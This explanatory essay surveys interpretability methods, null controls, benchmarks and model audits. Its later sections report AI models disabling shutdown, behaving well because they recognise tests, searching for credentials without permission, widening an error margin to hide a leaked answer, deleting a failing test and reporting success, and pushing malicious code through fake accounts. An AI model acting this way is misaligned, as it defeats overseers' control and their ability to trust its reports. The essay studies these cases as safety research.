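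Their main argument is that a large model can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp without losing something. The model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what it does, a far smaller program could probably do the same job. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, starting with the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

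They also cite past problems with interpretability research. One method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly determined a classifier's decision, but its results barely changed when researchers randomised some of the classifier's layers. Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that performed one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

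Hendrycks and Hiscott would start with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach they call representation engineering. Researchers look for directions in this activity that correspond to traits such as honesty, then use them to monitor or change the model. As they note, this is closer to MRI, which does not trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

The argument about compression also counts against their own proposal, because a direction for honesty is an even shorter summary of a model than a circuit is, and it too can fail on rare cases. The experiments with emotion vectors showed that a direction's label can be a poor predictor of its effects.

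Opponents' best reply is to accept that people need high-level descriptions but ask how anyone would know that one is correct. Meteorologists can rely on pressure and temperature partly because physicists know how both arise from the motion of molecules. Geiger and colleagues add that exact access to every part of a network lets researchers hold claims about its structure to a much higher standard than claims about weather, brains or economies. The parasite features show the need for that standard, because the account of carrying fitted the model's answers and passed the swaps, and only a closer look at the directions involved revealed the problem.

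Work on the parts therefore needs hypotheses from a search from the top, and that search needs work on the parts because it is hard to tell a true hypothesis from a just-so story without it. The essay's verdict that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" dates from May 2025, before the J-lens experiments and the recent work on neurons. This newer work answers part of the complaint about the track record, but it doesn't offer a short description that covers the rare cases.

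### Between single features and whole behaviours

Researchers now know a good deal about single features and can steer broad traits, but they have few tested descriptions at the level between, such as "it checks whether the request is harmful, then decides whether to refuse". Part of the reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that feature studies describe features in isolation, while many behaviours come from interactions among components in several layers.

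A higher-level description also requires grouping features, which people still mostly do by hand, as in attribution graphs. Another researcher could group them differently, and causal abstraction can only test proposed groups, not find the right ones. Parcels are an attempt to form groups automatically from features that are active together, but such features need not work together. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented.

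Meanings also shift with context. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study in which the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT had a clear theme. In a different collection of text, the sentences that most activated it no longer had that theme. A description that labels neurons by such themes can be correct for one kind of text and wrong for another. GPT-2's additions suggest that the steps of a computation can also vary, even within one narrow task. A longer description could list the contexts, but nobody knows how many a large model would need. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such partial explanations are hard to reason about with causal abstraction, because it is a strict all-or-nothing relation.

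Causal abstraction lets a description leave out parts of the network, as long as matched interventions still give matching results. Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should have to justify each omission causally. They could swap the omitted part's activations between two inputs while holding the described part fixed. If the output stays the same, the omission is harmless for those inputs.

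The experiments that split activations into a J-space part and a remainder came close to this test, and their results for two-step questions were the opposite of their results for combining evidence. An omission that is safe for one task may therefore be a serious mistake for another. Omissions are probably most dangerous on unusual inputs, such as the scrambled request for malware on which the attribution graph failed.

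## Tests with known answers and null controls

With a flexible enough alignment map, researchers can find an algorithm even in an untrained network. Other interpretability tools can also produce convincing results where there is nothing to find. Researchers can check for this with a null control, where a sound method should find nothing, or by testing the tool on a system whose workings they already know. Brain researchers began to take such checks seriously after some embarrassing results.

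### What went wrong in brain imaging

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, a standard analysis found voxels that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had not corrected for multiple comparisons. If a scan has 50,000 voxels and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a test by luck, about 50 will pass even in a dead salmon. The simplest correction divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of voxels, which lowers the threshold for each voxel to 1 in a million.

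Corrections can also fail. Many fMRI studies accept a result only if a cluster of neighbouring voxels passes together, since large clusters rarely arise by chance. The probability of a large chance cluster depends on how similar neighbouring voxels are, and common software assumed that this similarity fades with distance faster than it does. In 2016, Anders Eklund and colleagues ran such analyses on scans of people at rest, so any task effect they found had to be false. They should have found an effect in 5 percent of the analyses, but with some settings they found one in up to 70 percent.

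In 2020, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on a single fMRI dataset. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and they disagreed about several of the hypotheses.

Interpretability has much the same problems. Searching 100,000 features for one that tracks a concept involves more comparisons than the salmon scan did. Scores for circuits can depend on minor choices about how to remove components, much as the 70 teams' results depended on how they analyzed the data. Brain researchers also used to pick the voxels with the strongest correlation and then report that correlation from the same data, which exaggerates it. For the same reason, some concept neurons looked much less selective on new examples.

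### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing each finding with what the same method finds in networks of the same design with random weights. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a model and picks the feature that best separates texts about deadlines from other texts. On new texts, the feature has an AUROC of 0.84. She then repeats the whole procedure, from training the SAE to choosing the best feature, on 20 random networks. Eighteen score between 0.62 and 0.83, and the other two score 0.85 and 0.86. The p-value is (1 + 2)/21 = 0.14, so although 0.84 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, it could easily have come from a network that had learned nothing.

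If no random network had reached 0.84, the p-value would have been 1/21, or 0.048. That is the smallest value possible with 20 networks, and it falls below the 0.05 threshold for one feature chosen in advance. If she tested 1,000 features this way, nearly 50 would reach it by chance. Dividing the threshold by 1,000 would require almost 20,000 random networks. She could use fewer by comparing the best of her 1,000 scores with the best of the 1,000 scores from each random network, so that every best score is chosen from the same number of scores.

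*The Dead Salmons* applied the test to BERT, using 100 random copies for comparison. At every layer, a probe distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but not significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a sentence containing "wonderful" has a different average activation from one containing "terrible", and a probe can learn that difference.

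Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in BERT's middle layers. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it was already in the word vectors that entered the network. In a third experiment, probes were used to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variance. Adding random layers above them reduced this to about 38 percent, while the trained final layers did clearly better than random ones. The model therefore represents geography, but most of what the probe finds is already in the word vectors. Researchers who want to know what a network computes should report a probe's gain over random layers, not over guessing.

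### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of control on SAEs. For each of several Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained SAEs on the finished model, on the model before training, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge which marked words in a text activated the feature.

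In the largest model, the label scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in another control, which gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding in one-layer models.

The features of the random models were real but trivial. One responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes or coaches, and another to "papers". Such features are easy to label, so they score well. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

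H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is one token's share of the feature's total activity. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models it stayed low. So SAEs do find something in trained models that is missing from random ones, but the most common score does not measure it.

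A method that reads a model's own dimensions instead of SAE features did better on the same control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) counted how many of 175 features the method could detect with a score of at least 0.75. It detected none in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, and 11 in an untrained Mistral 7B.

### Randomising the tool

Another control keeps the trained network but leaves part of the tool random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Gemma-2-2B while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

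The result is weaker evidence against SAEs than those figures suggest. The SAEs that came closest to matching fully trained ones on reconstruction, labels and editing had directions that could move up to 37 degrees from their starting points. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a direction that can turn 37 degrees toward a real feature has learned a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the SAE explained 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.79 when the directions could move up to 37 degrees and 0.85 with full training. The editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62.

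In a test of finding concepts, however, an SAE with completely fixed directions matched the trained one at one setting, with both scoring 0.70. In a dictionary of 73,728 entries, some will track almost any concept by chance, which is the same problem as in the salmon study. Other tests do distinguish trained SAEs from fixed ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes one in which researchers used SAE features to control GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John, and an SAE with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

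*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) found that a random dictionary detected the effects of further training on a model as well as a trained SAE did. The paper concludes that detecting these effects is not evidence about SAE features, though it tested only one random dictionary. Naming the features that changed still requires the trained SAE.

### Choosing a fair baseline

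Each control rules out a different explanation, so a method can pass one and fail another:

| What the researcher randomises | Explanation it rules out if the score drops |
|---|---|
| All the network's weights | The design and the input text produce the result |
| The layers, but not the word vectors | The word vectors already contain the result |
| The labels of the examples | The probe can fit any labels |
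| The SAE's directions | Any large dictionary would do |

The random case should also match the real one in every respect except the one under study. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used probes to look for categories of word meaning in Pythia-160M. It compared each category with random sets of tokens of similar frequency, length and type, and with labels shuffled among similar tokens. It also tested a probe given only those surface properties. Without such matching, a probe for animals might succeed because animal names tend to be short and common.

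### AxBench

Null controls show whether a result could arise from nothing, while benchmarks compare methods on a task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) takes 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features for Google's Gemma 2 models. In its detection test, a method has to tell whether a passage contains the concept. In the steering test, it has to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the request and for fluency, and combines the ratings as

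score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. Averaged over two layers in each of two models, the results included:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
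| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Simple baselines beat SAEs on both tests. The table also shows that a method's detection score is a poor guide to how well it steers, since the linear probe is among the best detectors but one of the worst methods for steering. The detection test is also fairly easy. Counting words, without looking inside the model, does about as well as the best SAE features.

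Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels partly caused the SAEs' low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this in *Steering LLMs?* by labelling features with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each site, they kept the 50 best feature-tag matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, SAEs then steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original study, though still not as well as prompting.

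This is good evidence against the claim that SAE features can't steer, but weaker evidence against the ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen selected features that matched their labels well, whereas *AxBench* sampled its concepts from the whole list. They also used tags that were simpler than the original labels, and prompting improved with these tags too. The method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

Which method is best now depends on what counts as a cost. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, noticed that a prompt changes the model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, while ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They instead compute the strength from each activation h:

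h′ = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and b are trained so that the result imitates a successful prompt. The best versions compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench*.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, and measured the damage to knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. No method that edits activations made a model express the concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects. The all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept rating on Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points out of 2, but lowered normalised scores on the side-effect tests by an average of 0.12.

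The ranking may also reflect how carefully researchers tuned each method. LoRA scored about 0.64 on Gemma-2-2B in the original study. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) chose LoRA's training rate by steering score and reported 0.914. The set-ups differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but 0.914 is well above the original study's score for prompting on that model.

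The steering score sometimes gives odd results. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a model steered toward alcohol scored 1.5 for correctly translating "good evening" into French and then advising the user to drink responsibly. A model steered toward Spain wrote its code comments in Spanish but scored zero for the concept. More importantly, prompting does well without any knowledge of the model's internals, so *AxBench* measures whether a method is useful for control, not whether it describes the model correctly.

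### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs on several tasks, including label accuracy, feature absorption, removing unwanted knowledge and editing facts. No single design is best on all of them, but Korznikov and colleagues describe BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art on the benchmark. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

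*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calls the benchmark's measures proxies for researchers' actual goal of finding features that match meaningful directions in the model. The frozen SAEs did well on two of the tasks, which shows how far a proxy can be from that goal. Another of the benchmark's scores measures whether removing a few features disables the probe for one concept without disabling the others. This score was higher for a random model than for a trained one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the score is relative to the accuracy of each model's own probes, and the random model's probes were much less accurate even before any features were removed.

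### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) tests methods for finding circuits and variables on four tasks and five models. In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's components or connections by importance. The benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from that ranking and measures how much of the model's behaviour each one reproduces. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a method that recovers most of the behaviour with a tenth of the connections scores higher than one that needs half. Methods that estimate effects from gradients or learn which components to keep did best.

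In the other track, a method has to find where the model stores a given variable, and the benchmark tests the answer with interchange interventions. Distributed alignment search performed best, and SAE features did no better than the model's own neurons. The search has the advantage of learning from the variable it has to find, but that doesn't explain why SAE features failed to beat neurons.

A public competition later in 2025 improved both sets of scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped to find circuits. Methods with non-linear maps made substantial gains in locating variables. Those gains need to be checked against a null control, because a flexible map could score well by learning the task itself instead of finding where the model does it.

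Neither track tests whether anyone could have thought of the variable in the first place, because the benchmark supplies the hypothesis.

### Systems whose workings are known

The strictest test of a method is to apply it to a system that someone already understands. Jonas and Kording did this with a microprocessor, and removing transistors gave misleading results. So did recording when each transistor switched. Some switched most often when the last pixel drawn on the screen had a certain brightness, so a neuroscientist might have called them brightness detectors, although they don't serve that function. A method that looked for shared patterns across all the transistors did better and picked up the chip's clock signal. The clock can be found without a new method, but this result shows that a method can partly pass the test.

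Researchers can test a method for finding circuits by checking whether it recovers the steps of a program they have built into a transformer. Tracr, a tool that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, compiles a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into a transformer's weights. Compiled networks are unusually tidy, however, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a trained model. InterpBench, a later collection, contains transformers trained to carry out known programs in chosen parts of the network, which gives them more ordinary weights. Researchers can also test a whole audit by planting an objective in a model and checking whether the audit finds it.

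An even simpler test of SAEs uses artificial activations built exactly as the superposition hypothesis describes. Korznikov and colleagues gave 3,200 features random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 percent of them, but BatchTopK SAEs recovered only three features, despite explaining about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. Explained variance was 71 percent for all four designs, so it could not be used to tell that TopK had recovered more features.

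Crowding probably explains much of the failure. In an easier test by Heap and colleagues, with 512 features in 256 dimensions, SAEs recovered almost all the features when the sparsity penalty was right, but nobody knows how crowded a real model is. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used more realistic artificial data, in which features occur together or form hierarchies, and again found that good reconstruction did not guarantee good features. They argue that an SAE design that fails on data built to satisfy the hypothesis is unlikely to work on a real model. For safety work, the missing rare features are the main worry, because a dangerous tendency may seldom be active.

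### Which methods have passed

| Method | Random or untrained control | Known answers and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Failed for sentiment in BERT, passed for parts of speech in its middle layers | Among the best at detection, poor at steering |
| SAE features | Label scores failed in larger models, spread over tokens passed | Missed most rare features in artificial data, no better than neurons at locating variables |
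| A model's own dimensions | Passed in two models, mostly passed in a third | Equal to SAE features at locating variables |
| Alignment with linear maps | Accuracy rose with the model's own | Best original method for locating variables |
| Alignment with flexible maps | Failed | Higher scores than linear maps |
| Communities of attention heads | Passed | Recovered part of a published circuit |

The table omits attribution graphs, the J-lens, activation verbalizers and the NeuroCogMap parcels because nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for them. Korznikov and colleagues note that their frozen baselines would also work for transcoders, which attribution graphs depend on, but have not tried this. The labels in an attribution graph could have the same weakness as SAE labels.

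The main experiments with attribution graphs and the J-lens are less exposed to this problem. An untrained network does not answer "Austin", so replacing Texas with California could not change that answer to "Sacramento". For these methods, the more useful control is to swap unrelated directions of equal size in the trained model and count how often the predicted answer still appears.

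## Audits of real models

Amodei wanted a scan that would find tendencies to lie or to seek power. Such a scan is hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows beforehand whether the model has the problem. Researchers can avoid this by planting a problem themselves.

### A model with a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to investigate the model. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. Marks's group taught the model a list of supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then exploited flaws on the list that it hadn't been trained to exploit, so it seemed to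 have acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The game shows that access matters, but not how much the tools for examining the model's internals added, because every team that had them could also read the documents that taught the model about the flaws. A cleaner comparison would give one team only the weights and another only the data.

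In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cites the game as a good measure of progress, because researchers can hardly succeed at it without understanding something about the model. The team is also wary of models altered for an experiment, because their quirks may not occur in ordinary models. An objective planted in a few rounds of extra training could be easier to find than one that developed gradually.

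### What an auditor can learn by reading and asking

Internal tools also have to improve on simpler methods. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled its own shutdown while solving a series of math problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

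Experiments by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues support the same conclusion. Another model predicted the effects of editing a prompt no better with internal tools than with the transcript alone. But reading a transcript works only if it contains the relevant reasoning, so internal tools are most likely to help when a model recognises something and doesn't mention it.

### Models that recognise a test

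When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. According to the DeepMind essay, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the simple vector. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used this case to argue for judging interpretability by concrete safety tasks.

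Anthropic looked for the same problem in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes two detectors. One was a probe, calculated as the difference in mean activations between prompts that presented a situation as a test and prompts that described the same situation without calling it a test. The other was an activation verbalizer, which the team applied to the colon after "Assistant".

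After removing transcripts that openly mentioned testing, the team found awareness of being tested in 7.6 percent of the model's turns in simulated audits. In most of these turns, the model did not mention it. Another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In ordinary coding sessions inside the company, the team found such awareness in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 percent.

That difference is encouraging, but coding sessions are an easy control to pass. Many of the audits involved dramatic situations, such as a user trying to buy enriched uranium, and a verbalizer might describe any such scene as a safety test. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real high-stakes conversations. The two detectors agreed only weakly, and Anthropic called its probe somewhat noisy, so it took its examples from transcripts that both had flagged.

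The team then subtracted three vectors related to tests and monitoring from an early version of the model. As a control, it also subtracted vectors for irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving. Subtracting the test and monitoring vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly because the model helped more with misuse. Deception changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

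Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody knows how much of the awareness the steering removed, which could be anywhere from 1 percent to all of it. Therefore, neither the steered rate nor the 8 percent for Sonnet 4.5 is an estimate of how a model would behave if it never suspected a test. The blog's preferred solution is less obvious tests, which require no interpretability.

### Features for risky actions

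Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes pursued a user's goal by means the user had not approved. In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a coding task and searched for them where it had no permission to look. Anthropic found that sparse autoencoder features for security risks and unsafe code were active during the search, and that the unsafe-code feature peaked at the riskiest step. The model therefore represented the danger while it continued the search.

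Astral Codex Ten reports that blocking these features made the model more aggressive, but in the example that Anthropic published, both suppressing and amplifying the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model search for credentials less. Suppressing it led the model to work on the task by ordinary means without considering the search, while amplifying it made the model more often stop, call the task unsafe and refuse.

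In other cases, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification produced refusals. Anthropic suspects that these features represent both the forbidden act and the idea that it is wrong, so that a little amplification would make the act more salient and a lot would trigger a refusal. As evidence, it notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But their similarity to it is only 0.13, so they are nearly at right angles to it. A developer who knew only the feature's label could not have predicted how a given amount of amplification would affect the model.

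The effects of emotion vectors were just as hard to predict from their names. Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" vector made Mythos Preview deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Adding frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In the earlier experiments on Sonnet 4.5, however, adding the "calm" vector made blackmail less likely. Similar vectors can therefore increase one kind of misconduct and reduce another, so keeping a model calm would not necessarily make it safer.

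Anthropic also tried to find out why some of this behaviour had increased during training. Comparing features before and after training did not clearly explain the increase, partly because the effects of individual features also changed during training. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data for phrases and commands from the bad episodes found examples that had rewarded very similar actions.

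### What the verbalizers added

In another episode, the model was told not to read certain database records, but it saw the answer anyway through an overly broad search. It submitted that answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. The verbalizer described an attempt to cheat while keeping "plausible deniability". This description was accurate, but the model had also written in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so an attentive reader would have noticed the cheating without the verbalizer.

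Anthropic also argued that the leak itself was an accident, because no worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search. Another episode shows why this is weak evidence. The model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about a tenth of the tokens, but no autoencoder feature for graders was active. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that its autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature. If so, the autoencoder may also have lacked a feature that would have been active in the database episode.

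The verbalizer could be wrong here too. According to the instructions, most of the reward came from making the tests pass, so any reader of the text could have inferred that there was a grader. The team did not test whether thoughts about the grader affected what the model did.

Anthropic also searched training transcripts for features related to deception, cheating and similar concepts. It flagged a transcript if a feature was more active than in 99 percent of a reference collection. Another model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. This threshold flags about 1 in 100 ordinary transcripts for each feature, so the number of flags is a poor measure of how common a problem is, but flagging does give reviewers a short list to read. One flagged transcript showed the model searching its computer for the criteria that would decide its score.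 Anthropic sometimes fixed problems it found this way, but never trained the model directly on the features, which could have taught it to represent the same thoughts differently.

Anthropic now regularly reviews models' internals in its audits, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 has a similar section. The company's J-lens experiments came closest to the scan-and-treat cycle that Amodei described. In those experiments, training Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethics made its progress reports more honest.

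### The incidents of 2026 and METR's review

Models' behaviour revealed the most serious problems of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

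Newer models behaved better in this evaluation, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed that they were being tested. A reliable measure of test awareness would settle the dispute, but the tools used on Mythos Preview evidently haven't done so.

In April, Anthropic called the risk from misaligned models very low. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low" because these and similar incidents had made the company less certain.

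Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the full argument, which includes the claim that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The company bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, the particular training these models received, and its alignment assessment. In the April system card, readings of model internals were one part of the alignment assessment. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

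METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought, based on unpublished examples, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

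Internal evidence therefore did little to support METR's agreement. Limited capability is a reason for reassurance that does not depend on interpretability tools, and it will weaken as models improve. The reviewers also could not run the tools themselves. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Later reviews could therefore examine the internal evidence directly.

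### The pragmatic turn and its critics

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's team had concluded that researchers should stop waiting for a complete account of a model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team advises starting from a real safety goal, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and then trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and probes. The team also welcomes exploratory work, but says it should show signs of being useful for some task after a set period, ideally about two weeks.

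The team based this advice on its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving their reconstructions and felt afterwards that it had learned little, because nobody knew how much a given reduction in error mattered. It learned more from practical tests, which showed that autoencoders are better for discovering the unexpected, such as a hidden goal, than for studying a known concept. Introducing an interview with Nanda, the podcaster Robert Wiblin summarized him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

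Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that nobody could have planned the most important scientific breakthroughs by asking what use they would have. He thinks this reasoning steers people away from the deep questions. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries and wants part of the field to continue it, but argues that researchers do more of it than its value justifies because they enjoy it.

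*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that pragmatists compare resource-intensive work on internals with methods that never look inside the model. Only projects that improve a score survive this comparison, whether or not they explain anything. The paper also criticizes natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

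The pragmatists have the better record so far in diagnosis. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, a simple vector was enough to correct a test result that would otherwise have been badly misleading. But the critics are right that such tools, including the vector for test awareness, only help with problems somebody has already thought of. Showing that a model has no dangerous tendencies at all would require something much closer to full understanding, which the pragmatists have stopped pursuing and the ambitious programme has not come close to providing.

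### Why a clean scan proves less than a bad one

When an internal tool finds a problem, people can check it. They can read the transcript, change the activations or search the training data, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when descriptions of Claude's activations kept mentioning Russian. If the tool was wrong, they lose some time. When a tool finds nothing, people have nothing to check, so they can rely on the result only as far as the tool can detect problems of that kind.

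An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose one model in ten has a certain dangerous tendency, and a scan detects it in 40 percent of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 2 percent of the others. After a positive result, the probability that the model has the tendency is

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.69

After a negative result, it is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.98) = 0.06

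A positive result raises the probability of a problem from 10 to 69 percent, while a negative one lowers it only to 6 percent. The scan would have to detect about 91 percent of cases for a negative result to lower the probability below 1 percent. An audit team could test whether it does by planting problems in other models. Showing that detection rate with 95 percent confidence would require the scan to find all 33 of 33 planted problems, whereas the 2025 game had one. The result would apply to natural problems only if they are as hard to find as planted ones.

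The null controls are important for audits because false alarms weaken the evidence from a positive result. If the scan wrongly flagged 20 percent of healthy models, a positive result would raise the probability of a problem only to 18 percent.

Even a search of plain transcripts can miss things. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company noticed the omission while collecting material for METR, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This negative result is much stronger because the company knew what it was looking for, searched widely, and found the four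 known cases again. No comparable search of a model's activations is possible yet, because nobody has a complete list of what to look for.

### How near the 2027 goal is

In April 2025, Amodei announced Anthropic's goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic's tools have detected some problems. They exposed test awareness that models did not mention, helped trace a fault to bad training data, and picked out transcripts that deserved a closer look. None of these uses was a routine part of releasing a model when Amodei announced the goal.

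The "most" and "reliably" requirements are much harder to meet. Knowing whether a tool finds most problems requires an estimate of how many there are, and Anthropic has published no detection rate for naturally arising problems. Reliability requires different tools to agree, but the two detectors of test awareness in Mythos Preview barely agreed. METR's reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods as a whole, of which interpretability is only one part, would detect a higher level of risk.

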